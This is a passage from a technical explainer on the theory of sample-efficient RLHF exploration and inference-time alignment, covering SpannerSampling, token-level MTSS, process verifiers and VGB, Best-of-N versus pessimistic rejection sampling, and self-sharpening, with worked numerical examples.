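With β = 0.1 and the estimate (1, 2), which is right about the good answer but very wrong about the gibberish, the policy without truncation gives gibberish 95 per cent of the time, about 955,000 times as often as the base policy. With truncation, the algorithm sets the gibberish's predicted advantage to zero because it has no scored pair in that direction. The gibberish becomes rare again, and the largest ratio to the base policy drops to 957, for the good answer.

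Ignoring a direction is risky if the reward there is high. But even if the gibberish had a reward of 1, the optimal policy would produce it only about once in a thousand responses, because it is so rare under the base policy. A direction that the optimal policy uses often would have appeared during the spanner phase.

Foster and colleagues prove that the largest ratio for a truncated policy is at most 2e² · C_cov, or about 14.8 times C_cov. The proof compares the truncated policy with the optimal one. Fix x and y′, and let w(y) = exp(⟨θ*, v⟩/β) be the weight that y would get if the algorithm knew θ*. Let W be the average of w(y) over draws from the base policy. Then w(y)/W is exactly π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), which is at most C_cov. The argument has three steps:

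1. If u(v) is at most ν, the predicted advantage is within β of the truth, so the weight of y in the truncated policy is at most e · w(y). If u(v) is larger, the weight is exactly 1.
2. The truncated policy divides by its own average weight. Suppose at least half of the optimal policy's responses have u(v) at most ν. These responses contribute at least W/2 to the average of w, and the algorithm's weights for them are too small by at most a factor of e. The average weight is therefore at least W/(2e).
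3. The ratio is thus at most 2e² · max{w(y), 1}/W. The term w(y)/W is at most C_cov, as noted. The weight w(y′) equals 1, because y′ has no advantage over itself, so 1/W is the ratio π*/π_ref for y′ and is also at most C_cov.

SoftmaxSampler needs a parameter M at least four times the largest ratio, so SpannerSampling sets M to 8e² · C_cov. The assumption in step 2 can fail for some prompts and some choices of y′, but the spanner phase makes such failures rare. These failures cannot raise the number of calls, because the sampler stops after a fixed number of attempts.

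Both M and T_span depend on C_cov, so the algorithm needs C_cov, or an upper bound on it, as an input. It has no procedure for estimating C_cov, which is a property of the optimal policy it is trying to find.

### What SpannerSampling guarantees

Three errors contribute to the shortfall of a truncated policy:

- The average squared error of the predicted reward differences, divided by β.
- R_max · C_cov times the share of uncertain pairs on well-covered prompts, which falls as T_span grows.
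- R_max times the share of prompts that the spanner doesn't cover well, which falls as T_prompt grows.

The exploration phase reduces the squared error. Each scored pair adds to the algorithm's knowledge of a direction that the current policy uses, and the elliptic potential argument limits how often this knowledge can be poor. Over T_exp rounds, the average squared error is of order d²R_max²/T_exp. Dividing by β and setting the result equal to ε gives T_exp of order d²R_max²/(βε). The spanner adds a number of pairs of order d/ν², which is d²R_max²/β². Theorem 3.1 combines the two. Up to logarithmic factors, SpannerSampling needs

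T_data of order (R_max²/β) · d²/min{ε, β} and

T_comp of order C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · T_data².

The feedback bound does not contain C_cov. For ε at most β, it grows like 1/(βε) as ε shrinks, the same rate as for KL-UCB. Its dependence on d and R_max matches the best possible for linear bandits.

For R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and d = 10, T_data is about 10⁴ and T_comp is about 10¹⁰ · C_cov, ignoring constants and logarithms. The spanner phase accounts for almost all of the sampling. It uses about 10⁶ prompts and draws about 10⁴ · C_cov pairs for each, while the whole exploration phase takes about 10⁴ · C_cov calls.

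At β = 0.1, SpannerSampling's ten thousand scores are not much of a saving over Online DPO, whose lower bound never exceeds exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at this β. At β = 0.05, that bound can be as large as 485 million, while T_data for SpannerSampling rises only to about 40,000.

The theorem bounds the average shortfall of the T_exp policies produced in the exploration phase, and the algorithm returns one of them at random. The returned policy's shortfall can therefore exceed ε even when the bound on the average holds. Foster and colleagues note that one could fix this by estimating each policy's value and keeping the best, but they omit this step for simplicity.

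### How closely this matches the lower bound

Theorem 2.1 shows that T_comp must grow in proportion to C_cov in the worst case, at least until C_cov reaches the theorem's other two terms. The T_comp of SpannerSampling also grows in proportion to C_cov, but the two results match in no other respect. For C_cov = 957 and the other values above, the upper bound is about 10¹³ sampling calls, more than any developer would pay for. The lower bound from Theorem 2.1 is practically trivial in this case, because with d = 10 and β = 0.1 its first term is only about 1.05.

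The gap is even wider where the lower bound applies. At β = 0.1, the simplified form of Theorem 2.1 requires d to be at least 1,000. At that minimum, SpannerSampling has a T_data of about 10⁸ and a T_comp of about 10¹⁸ · C_cov. Foster and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could improve the polynomial factors in T_comp.

Part of the gap arises because SpannerSampling must allow for noise and for errors in every dimension. On the hidden-response problem with d = 8,000 and β = 0.05, two scores are enough for an algorithm designed for noise-free scores. SpannerSampling's allowance for noise and errors makes its threshold ν² about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the spanner phase would score the hidden response against the null response about 3.2 million times.

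SpannerSampling matches the lower bound's dependence on C_cov using only the weak oracle, and the lower bound holds even for algorithms with the strong oracle. So in the worst case, being able to sample from any θ cannot remove the proportional dependence on C_cov. These results don't establish whether it could reduce the other factors.

SpannerSampling also needs sampling calls after training, because it doesn't return weights that can be sampled from directly. To answer a prompt, it must draw a comparison response from the base policy and run SoftmaxSampler again, which takes on the order of C_cov calls per response. The constant factors are large too. With C_cov = 957 and T_exp = 10,000, the sampler draws about 2.4 million responses to estimate its normalising constant before it accepts any. The imitation step described earlier could turn the result into an ordinary softmax policy, but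 it has no useful guarantee on its running time for free text.

### Online DPO, XPO and SpannerSampling compared

SpannerSampling is improper in both phases. In the spanner phase, it checks a response's features before deciding whether to score it. In the exploration phase, it draws from truncated policies, which in general do not belong to the linear softmax class. Theorem 4.1, the hardness result for proper algorithms, therefore does not apply to it. On the logic puzzle used to prove that theorem, SpannerSampling draws from the base policy until clause responses appear and scores those whose features are new. Each clause response takes about exp(1/β) draws to find.

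In the table, orders of magnitude leave out logarithms and, for XPO, powers of R_max.

| | Online DPO | XPO | SpannerSampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback queries (T_data) | at least min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} in the worst case | d²/ε² | (R_max²/β) · d²/min{ε, β} |
| Sampling calls (T_comp) | equal to T_data | two per prompt, plus the calls needed to minimise the objective | C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · T_data² |
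| Oracle | strong | strong | weak |
| Proper exploration | yes | yes | no |
| Cost of one response from the final policy | one strong call | one strong call | about C_cov weak calls |

XPO's feedback bound can be smaller than SpannerSampling's when the target is loose. With d = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, XPO's bound is about 400 and SpannerSampling's is 10⁴. At ε = 0.01, XPO's is larger, at about 10⁶ compared with 10⁵.

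### Beyond linear policies

Foster and colleagues report no experiments, and SpannerSampling as they define it works only for linear softmax policies. This restriction is fundamental because the algorithm measures uncertainty with a matrix of feature differences, and its guarantee relies on rewards being linear in those differences. A network whose features change during training has no fixed matrix of this kind.

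They expect the method to extend fairly easily to classes with a bounded eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs on which each new reward can still differ noticeably from a prediction that fits all the earlier ones. For linear functions it is about d. They are much less sure how to handle realistic classes such as transformers, the networks behind current language models. Using extra draws to find representative responses may well still work, but the definition of a spanner would have to change. They also ask whether a different training objective could produce policies that explore as well as truncated ones, since Theorem 4.1 rules out only objectives whose policies stay in the linear softmax class.

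*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently because of how they choose responses to compare. Its own algorithm targets uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy, which is similar to the idea behind the spanner. The algorithm needs on the order of ε^−(2+β) comparisons to reach an average error of ε, and the bound is polynomial in all the other parameters. But the result covers only problems without prompts, and one of those parameters is the number of possible responses, which is enormous for free text.

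*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) allows penalties other than KL and a broader model of preferences. It assumes one oracle that samples from any policy in the class, much like the strong oracle, and another that returns a regularised maximum-likelihood fit. Its guarantee of fast learning also assumes good data coverage. An algorithm with only the weak oracle would have to use sampling calls to obtain much of what these assumptions provide.

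For neural networks, practical methods replace the matrix with other measures of uncertainty. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) guides exploration with an epistemic neural network, which estimates how unsure the reward model is. With Google's Gemma models, the method needs fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from the whole method, which also updates the models continuously as labels arrive. *AERO* (2026) instead uses disagreement within an ensemble of models. It compares methods at equal numbers of oracle queries and reports computation separately.

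## Does exploring token by token need fewer sampling calls?

SpannerSampling draws whole responses, so its sampling cost grows with C_cov. But a language model writes one token at a time, and an algorithm can stop it after any token, read the text so far and continue from that point any number of times. Foster and colleagues use this to replace C_cov with a coefficient for single tokens, which can be exponentially smaller, but they need a stronger assumption about the optimal policy.

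### Twenty coin flips

To call the weak token-level oracle, the algorithm submits a prompt x, a position h and the h − 1 tokens already written (the prefix). It receives the next token, drawn from the base policy, and the feature vector φ_h of the extended text. With the strong version, it also submits a parameter θ_h, and the token is drawn from the token-level softmax policy with that parameter. T_comp now counts single tokens.

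The token-level coverage coefficient C_cond is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a next token to the base policy's, over all prompts, prefixes and tokens.

Suppose the base policy generates 20 tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. One fixed sequence earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β = 0.05. The optimal policy generates the rewarded sequence 99.8 per cent of the time, while the base policy generates it once in 2^20 = 1,048,576 responses, so C_cov is about a million. C_cond is only 2, because each token has probability 1/2 under the base policy and no policy can more than double that. With H tokens instead of 20 (and β small enough), C_cov is about 2^H and C_cond is still 2.

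An algorithm that draws whole responses needs about a million of them, or 21 million tokens, to draw the right sequence once. Redrawing only the wrong tokens would take two draws per token, or 40 in all, but the algorithm would have to be able to check after each token whether the sequence was still right.

For some problems, exploring token by token doesn't reduce the number of sampling calls. In the hidden-response problem behind Theorem 2.1, the base policy produces only two responses. Written as strings, they differ at a single token, so the ratio at that token equals the ratio for the whole response, and C_cond equals C_cov.

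C_cond can even be larger than C_cov, although *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* states that it never is. This can happen because C_cond is a maximum over all prefixes, including those the optimal policy almost never writes. In one example, responses have two tokens, and the base policy starts with 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, it writes 1 with probability 0.001. Every response starting with 1 has reward 1, while 01 has reward 0.5 and 00 has reward 0. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy almost always starts with 1, so C_cov is 2. After a 0, however, it would write 1 about 96 per cent of the time, which makes C_cond about 957.

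### Working backwards from the last token

To choose tokens well, an algorithm needs the value of each prefix, which is the KL-regularised reward of the best continuation. In the coin example, a prefix with a wrong token has value 0. The value of a right prefix is 1 minus β log 2 (about 0.035) for each remaining token, because the optimal policy must override a fair coin each time. The value therefore rises from 0.34 after the first right token to 1 after the last. With a single feature that is 1 if every token so far is right and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy is a token-level softmax policy, and θ_h is the value of a right prefix of length h.

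The algorithm MTSS (multi-turn spanner sampling) learns such parameters for all positions. For each position it keeps a core-set, a growing collection of informative prefixes with a next token, which plays the part of the spanner. It runs for a number of rounds of order d, up to logarithmic factors, and each round has two passes:

1. From the last position to the first, it fits θ_h. It takes each stored prefix and writes two kinds of continuation, one beginning with the stored next token and one with a fixed "anchor" token. The policies already fitted for later positions write the rest. The algorithm compares the rewards of the finished responses, after subtracting the KL penalty for the later tokens, and regresses the difference on the difference in features.
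2. From the first position to the last, it looks for a prefix and token whose features the core-set does not yet cover, and stores what it finds.

When a search finds nothing very uncertain at any position, the policies from that round are good enough to return. As in SpannerSampling, the algorithm truncates these policies and draws from them by rejection sampling with the weak oracle.

Suppose the right sequence is twenty 1s, the anchor is 0 and the core-sets already contain the right prefixes. At position 20, the algorithm completes nineteen 1s with a 1 and with a 0. The scores are 1 and 0, so θ_20 = 1. At position 19, it starts from eighteen 1s, adds a 1, and samples the last token from the policy it has just fitted, which nearly always gives a 1. The reward is 1 minus the penalty of 0.035, compared with 0 for the anchor, so θ_19 = 0.965. The same step gives the remaining values, down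 to θ_1 = 0.34.

Fitting forwards, from the first token to the last, would fail because the base policy completes the right sequence from a right first token only once in 524,288 attempts. The estimated value of that first token would therefore be close to zero.

The core-sets fill up quickly because the search can restart from stored prefixes. Once the first ten correct tokens are stored, finding the eleventh takes about two draws. An algorithm that started every response from scratch would need about 2,000 responses to get all eleven right.

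All the rewards in this procedure are for finished responses, so nobody has to judge a partial one. By Theorem 5.1, if the optimal policy is a token-level softmax policy, then MTSS comes within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ using

T_data polynomial in d, H, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and

T_comp polynomial in C_cond and T_data.

(B again bounds the length of the parameters. In their appendix, Foster and colleagues say T_data should also be polynomial in 1/β.) Neither bound contains the vocabulary size, so a "token" can also be a longer step, such as a lemma in a proof. But longer steps raise C_cond. For example, four steps of five coin flips each would give a C_cond of 32.

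The restarts are essential to results of this kind. Earlier work on reinforcement learning studied problems where the value is linear in the features and the best action beats the others by a clear gap. It found that learning can take an infeasible amount of data if every attempt must start from the beginning, but becomes feasible if the learner may return to states it has visited. Foster and colleagues show that β can take the place of the gap. Returning to an earlier state is hard for a robot but easy for a language model, because its state is just the text so far.

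### What the stronger assumption buys

The algorithm in the coin example needed few sampling calls mainly because the feature showed after every token whether the sequence was still right. If the feature were instead 0 at the first 19 positions and 1 only for the complete right sequence, the rewards and the optimal policy would be the same, and C_cond would still be 2. But the algorithm could not tell one prefix from another. It would have to try the 524,288 prefixes of 19 tokens more or less one by one, about 260,000 of them on average. It could instead guess complete sequences and have them scored, but that would be no quicker.

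Theorem 5.1 does not apply to this version because it assumes that the optimal policy is a token-level softmax policy. As in the earlier two-token example, linear rewards on whole responses do not make this true. When C_cond is low, finding a good token takes few sampling calls once the token values are known. But the theorem needs its assumption for those values to be learnable, because the assumption ensures that the features of a prefix carry information about how the response can end.

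Foster and colleagues regard the assumption as fairly minimal for work with token-level policies. Requiring the policy class to contain the optimal policy does seem natural. But the optimal policy has to look ahead, and they do not test empirically whether a network's last layer linearly represents the value of a half-finished proof.

SpannerSampling does not have this requirement. It can run on the weak token-level oracle, using H calls per response, if the reward is linear in the features of all positions taken together. The number of dimensions then rises from d to dH. In the coin example with one feature per position and ε = 0.05, its bounds give about 160,000 scores and 2 × 10^20 token draws, ignoring constants and logarithms.

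No comparable figure exists for MTSS, because Theorem 5.1 does not state its polynomials explicitly. Foster and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept. They say its dependence on the other parameters is much worse than SpannerSampling's, and they expect that more effort would tighten it. Extra polynomial factors can easily outweigh the gain for short responses. At H = 20, five extra factors of H would come to 3.2 million, more than the million saved. At H = 100, they would come to 10^10, far less than the C_cov of about 10^30 in the coin example.

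However, C_cov can get that large only if β is very small. C_cov never exceeds exp(R_max/β), so with R_max = 1 it can reach 2^100 only if β is below about 0.0144. At β = 0.1, C_cov is at most about 22,000, however long the response. The exponential saving therefore applies only to long responses with a weak KL penalty or with rewards that grow with length.

MTSS also departs slightly from the oracle model, because it needs the anchor token's features after every prefix. Foster and colleagues think a method like SpannerSampling's might remove this requirement.

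### When the values are only approximate

MTSS estimates prefix values itself. Developers more often train a separate model, called a process verifier, to judge partial responses and use it to steer sampling. The ideal verifier would return V(prefix), the average of exp(r*/β) over the base policy's completions of that prefix. An algorithm could then draw each token with probability proportional to its base probability times the V of the extended prefix. The responses would follow the optimal policy exactly, and the algorithm would need on the order of C_cond · H draws.

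Small verifier errors can ruin this procedure because their effects accumulate over a long response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely under the base policy. Responses containing *c* get zero reward, and all others get the same positive reward. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10 per cent, so the sampler picks *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. The total variation distance from the optimal policy is about 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000, where 1 means no overlap.

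A better sampler can't always repair such damage. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* measures a verifier by its Bellman error. A prefix's score should equal the average score of its one-step extensions under the base policy, and the Bellman error ε (unrelated to the target error) is the largest relative discrepancy between the two. Any sampler that gets within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target for every verifier with Bellman error up to ε needs time of order (1 + ε)^(2H/3) in the worst case. If we know only that one step changes the score by at most a factor of L, the bound is L^(2H/3).

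| Length H | (1 + ε)^(2H/3) for ε = 0.1 | The same for ε = 1/H |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 575 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.9 |

As the last column shows, the lower bound stops growing if the Bellman error shrinks in proportion to 1/H. The same paper proves that sequential Monte Carlo then takes only polynomial time. This method extends many partial responses in parallel, and at each step it drops some of those with low scores and copies those with high scores. For L = 2, ε = 1/H and a total variation distance of 0.1, its guarantee requires about 1.7 million partial responses at H = 20 and 12 million at H = 100.

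The guarantee contains a factor of L^6, which is manageable when L = 2 but not when rewards are all-or-nothing. In the coin example, a wrong last token cuts the value V from about 240 million to 1, so L is at least 240 million and the bound is useless. A variant that generates one response at a time, and accepts or rejects it by comparing it with the previous one, depends only linearly on L.

### Going back a step

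*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes VGB, a sampler that can delete mistakes as it generates text. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of all prefixes. At each step, the walk stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is the token's base probability times the verifier's score for the extended prefix, and the weight for deleting is the verifier's score for the current prefix.

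With these weights, errors in the scores of partial responses change how long the walk takes to settle, but not the proportions in which it eventually visits complete responses. If we multiply all the weights at a prefix by the prefix's base probability, each link between a prefix and its extension has the same weight in both directions, which is the extension's base probability times its score. A walk of this kind settles into visiting each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, to its parent, with weight π_ref(y | x) times its score. If the scores of complete responses are exact, the walk therefore visits them in proportion to π*(y | x).

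In another of the paper's examples, the walk corrects a mistake. Each token is 0 or 1 by a fair coin, the reward is the share of 1s, and β = 1/H. The verifier's scores lag by one token, so the score for a prefix doesn't depend on its last token. Sampling forwards with this verifier reproduces the base policy, which falls short of the optimum by 0.12. VGB can still use the late score because the walk can delete tokens. When the walk moves, it deletes the last token with probability 0.65 if that token is a 0 and 0.41 if it is a 1.

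If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true value, and scores for complete responses are exact, the walk needs on the order of H²(1 + ε_V)⁴ steps to settle. It may stop on a partial response and have to run again, which raises the total to on the order of H³ steps for a fixed ε_V. Each step takes on the order of C_cond operations, or on the order of the vocabulary size if that is small.

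VGB's guarantee and the lower bounds use different measures of error, which is why VGB can tolerate a constant error at any length while the lower bounds seem to require one that shrinks like 1/H. VGB's ε_V compares a score with the true value, whereas the Bellman error in the lower bounds compares it with the scores one step later. Bellman errors that all point the same way multiply, so after H steps a score can be off by a factor of (1 + ε)^H. For ε = 0.1 and H = 100 that is about 14,000, which makes VGB's guarantee exponential in H as well. With ε = 1/H the factor never exceeds e ≈ 2.72. The late verifier has a Bellman error of about 0.86 at any length, but its errors don't build up, and all its scores are within a factor of 2 of the true values. It is therefore far from the worst verifier with that Bellman error, which is the case the lower bounds describe.

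Experiments with trained verifiers partly support the theory. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, wrote test cases for Python functions, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* compared the distribution of valid test cases with the target. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for sampling forwards, a gap of about two standard errors. The methods were about equal on two other measures. The walk in these experiments stopped at the first complete response, which saves time but can bias the output. According to the paper, the benefits of VGB largely require more computation.

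It is hard for a trained model to meet an accuracy guarantee on every prefix. The paper also considers verifiers whose relative error is small only on average over the prefixes that the optimal policy generates. VGB then takes on the order of H⁵ steps, and its guarantee is much weaker. For H = 20 and ε_V = 1, responses that account for at least 90 per cent of the optimal policy's probability each keep at least 1/38,400 of their probability under that policy. Drawing many responses and choosing the best can still give a high reward, but it requires more sampling.

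Even this average is hard to guarantee, because standard training controls a different average. Developers usually fit a verifier by regression on completions from the base policy, which rarely generates the prefixes that matter most when coverage is poor. The paper proves that neither a small average relative error under the base policy nor a bound on the absolute error of the scores is enough for any efficient sampler. The regression also needs a reward for every completion, so training a verifier that reduces the number of sampling calls may take a lot of feedback, which VGB's bounds don't count.

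## What must be paid in samples when no new feedback is collected?

Developers often have no rater to ask. They may have a reward model, a network that learned from earlier judgements to predict a response's score, or only the language model itself. T_data is then zero, and an algorithm can only draw samples. With an imperfect reward model, poor coverage limits how good the final response can be, however many samples the algorithm draws.

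### What a fixed reward model allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this problem one prompt at a time. The algorithm draws N responses from the base policy. With each response it receives the log-probability and a score r̂(x, y) from the reward model, and at the end it must return one response. The aim is a high true reward r*, without a KL penalty. The algorithm never observes r*, so the result depends on the reward model's error:

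ε_RM² = the average of (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² over responses from the base policy.

The benchmark is any policy π* that one would like to match, and the measure of coverage is an average:

C_avg = the average of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses from π*.

C_cov is the largest ratio, which can be far higher than the average. Suppose π* gives some response once in 1,000 draws, the base policy gives it once in a million, and the two policies otherwise agree. C_cov is then 1,000, but that response adds only 1 to the average, so C_avg is about 2.

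Huang and colleagues prove that error and coverage together limit every algorithm. For any value C from 16 up to the largest the base policy allows, there are rewards for which the algorithm falls short of a policy with C_avg at most C by at least

¼ · √(C · ε_RM²).

N does not appear in this bound. To see why, suppose the base policy gives each of two answers, P and Q, with probability 0.001, and all other answers are worth 0. The reward model scores both P and Q at 0.5, but one is really worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. The squared error is 2 × 0.001 × 0.2² = 0.00008, so ε_RM is about 0.009. A policy that always gives the better answer earns 0.7 and has a C_avg of 1,000. An algorithm can draw a billion responses without learning which answer is better, so in at least one of the two cases (P is better or Q is better) it earns no more than 0.5 on average. With a reward oracle, it could identify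 the better answer from two noise-free scores.

The feedback count is zero here only because somebody collected the feedback earlier. If developers fit a linear reward model with d features to n noisy scores of base-policy responses, ε_RM² is typically of order d/n. The limit is then of order √(C · d/n), so n must grow in proportion to C to keep the quality the same. Offline alignment similarly needs more labels when coverage is poor.

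### Why a larger N can hurt Best-of-N

Best-of-N, the most common method for this setting, draws N responses and returns the one with the highest r̂. Huang and colleagues show that, once N exceeds C_avg by a logarithmic factor, its shortfall is at most of order

R_max · C_avg · log(R_max/ε_RM)/N + √(N · ε_RM²).

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*. The second term rises with N. Best-of-N can return y only if y is among the N draws, so it returns y with probability at most N · π_ref(y | x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses it returns is therefore at most √(N · ε_RM²). A larger sample raises this bound and can include rarer responses, on which the reward model may be badly wrong.

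The earlier gibberish example shows both effects. The base policy gives the good answer once in 1,000 draws and gibberish once in a million. Suppose the reward model scores the good answer at 0.9 instead of 1, the gibberish at 1 instead of 0, and every bad answer correctly at 0. Best-of-N then returns gibberish whenever the sample contains any.

| N | Good answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
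| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% |

The best N depends on C_avg and ε_RM, which the developer usually doesn't know and which change from prompt to prompt. Even the best N can leave Best-of-N well short of the quality limit. With R_max = 1, C_avg = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, the bound is lowest at an N of about 440, where it gives a shortfall of about 0.31, compared with a quality limit of about 0.03 (both figures ignore constants). Better analysis can't close this gap entirely, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with constant C_avg on which Best-of-N falls short by order ε_RM^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. At ε_RM = 0.001, ε_RM^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times ε_RM.

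Best-of-N does better when the largest ratio is also small. If N is proportional to the largest ratio times log(R_max/ε_RM), its shortfall has the same form as the quality limit, except that the largest ratio replaces C_avg and the root contains an extra logarithm.

### Limiting the ratio separately from N

In Best-of-N, a single number sets both how many responses the algorithm examines and how far it may move from the base policy. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, uses a second number η > 0 for the distance. (They write β, which here already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) The algorithm has three steps:

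1. Draw N responses from the base policy and find the number λ for which the weights w(y) = max{(r̂(x, y) − λ)/η, 0} average to 1.
2. Draw up to N more responses, accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R_max − λ)/η, and return the first one accepted.
3. If there is none, return one more draw from the base policy.

This is rejection sampling, as in SoftmaxSampler, but the weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. The target policy π_ref · w maximises the average of r̂ minus η times the χ² divergence from the base policy. That divergence equals (C_avg − 1)/2, where C_avg is computed for the new policy, so the objective penalises the quantity that determines how much harm the reward model's errors can do. Researchers call this caution about uncertain rewards pessimism.

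The value of η suggested by theory is √(ε_RM²/C_avg), which is about 0.0001 in the gibberish example. This makes λ about 0.80 and M about 2,000. The target policy then gives the good answer 99.8 per cent of the time and gibberish 0.2 per cent. A larger N makes the estimate of λ more accurate but doesn't change these proportions, because no response can become more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy.

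For any η, the shortfall is at most of order

√(C_avg · ε_RM²) + η · C_avg + ε_RM²/η

once N is at least of order R_max/η, up to logarithms. With the suggested η, all three terms are of order √(C_avg · ε_RM²), which matches the quality limit up to a constant. The algorithm then needs N of order √C_avg · R_max/ε_RM. For the numbers above (C_avg = 10, ε_RM = 0.01), that is about 320 draws without logarithms. Leaving out the logarithm for Best-of-N too gives a best N of about 160.

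Huang and colleagues also prove that any algorithm of this kind needs at least about 1/ε_RM draws to reach the quality limit, even when C_avg is small. Their lower bound doesn't show whether the factor √C_avg in the number of draws is necessary. The developer still has to choose η without knowing C_avg or ε_RM, but with a poor choice the results no longer get steadily worse as N grows.

A KL penalty would also limit the distance independently of N. But its weights are exponential in the reward, so rejection sampling could take exp(R_max/β) draws, and on some problems no β gives the same guarantee.

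### Tests on mathematics and chemistry questions

For each question, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses and ran both methods on random subsets, with N = 8,192. They used the best η for InferenceTimePessimism but did not tune N for Best-of-N. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from the base policy. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

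| Base policy, task | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.1 ± 2.0 | +4.2 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +63.7 ± 1.8 | +53.2 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | LLAMA-RM | +133.1 ± 12.2 | +129.6 ± 11.6 |

Best-of-N did worse than a single draw with OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, and pessimism prevented this drop. Pessimism could hurt performance when the reward model was better, as in the third row, even though the pessimistic method was the only one whose parameter had been tuned. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant.

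Huang and colleagues suspect that their method's advantage doesn't show on these tasks because each answer is either right or wrong. If the base policy is right with probability p, a policy that gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the base policy, gives each one with 1/p times the base policy's probability. Because this ratio is the same for every right answer, C_avg equals the largest ratio, and Best-of-N is close to optimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that in many practical settings the true reward is either binary or observable only through noisy pairwise comparisons, whereas Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall in expected reward. The worst-case gap between the two methods may therefore matter less in practice than the theory suggests.

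### When the model is its own judge

A developer without a reward model can still use the language model's own ratings. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls any training that moves a model towards the responses it rates highest "sharpening". Its theory uses the simplest rating, the log-probability of the whole response. The goal is then a model that nearly always gives y*(x), the most likely response under the original model.

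Sharpening saves computation later, though it adds no information, because the most likely response y*(x) can be hard to find even with access to the model. Suppose a model starts with A 60 per cent of the time and then picks one of ten continuations uniformly at random, so each complete response has probability 0.06. Otherwise it starts with B and continues with C nine times in ten, which gives BC a probability of 0.36. Picking the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding) leads to A and misses BC. Ten random draws contain BC with probability 98.8 per cent, and comparing log-probabilities then identifies it as the most likely response. If training raises the probability of BC above one half, greedy decoding also finds it, because each of its tokens then has a conditional probability above one half.

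The algorithm receives n prompts and draws N responses to each, along with their probabilities under the base model. Its cost is the total m = n · N. This is the sample-and-evaluate model, which Huang and colleagues later extended with reward-model scores. The algorithm succeeds if, on all but a share ε of prompts, the new model gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. Coverage is again an average, this time over prompts:

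C_sharp = the average of 1/π_ref(y*(x) | x).

If y*(x) has probability 0.5 on 999 prompts in 1,000 and probability 0.0001 on the remaining one, C_sharp is about 12. The largest ratio for a policy that always gives y*(x) is 10,000.

The basic method, SFT-Sharpening, keeps the most likely of the N responses to each prompt and trains the model to imitate them. It needs N of order C_sharp/ε, up to a factor that depends on δ. By Markov's inequality, y*(x) can be rarer than one in C_sharp/ε on at most a share ε of prompts, and the algorithm may fail on those. On the rest, N draws will probably include y*(x). The number of prompts it needs is of order log|Π|/(δε), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Multiplying the two gives

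m of order C_sharp · log|Π|/(δε²),

up to logarithmic factors in δ and the failure probability. For constant δ, a lower bound matches this up to logarithms. Some policy classes require m of order C_sharp · log|Π|/ε² from any algorithm that draws the same number of responses to every prompt.

Choosing N separately for each prompt avoids this bound and reduces 1/ε² to 1/ε. For example, the algorithm can track p, the highest probability among the responses drawn so far, and stop after several times 1/p draws, because any more likely response would almost certainly have appeared by then. It then draws a number of responses proportional to C_sharp on the average prompt, instead of C_sharp/ε on every prompt.

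A reinforcement-learning version with XPO's exploration bonus can avoid the dependence on coverage for some policy classes. If the base model is a linear softmax policy with known features, and y*(x) beats every other response by a clear margin, m is polynomial in d even where C_sharp is exponential in d. About d suitable pairs of log-probabilities are enough to determine the model's parameter, as with the earlier oracle that returns log-probabilities. But this version must be able to request the probability of a response it has not drawn, and m doesn't include the computation needed to minimise XPO's objective.

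In experiments with up to 50 draws per prompt, picking the most likely response beat ordinary sampling for every model and task. It also beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, and most of the gain came within 10 or 20 draws. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on the selected responses raised its accuracy by 19 per cent on MATH but only 2 per cent on GSM8K, both relative to greedy decoding. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, on combinations of model and task that had already looked promising.

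More draws sometimes reduced accuracy, as with a faulty reward model. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, for example, the most likely responses tended to be short and to skip the reasoning. Fifty draws almost always included a correct answer, so coverage was not the main obstacle.

### What each framework counts

These results and those of Foster and colleagues all relate sampling to coverage, but their bounds can't be compared number for number.

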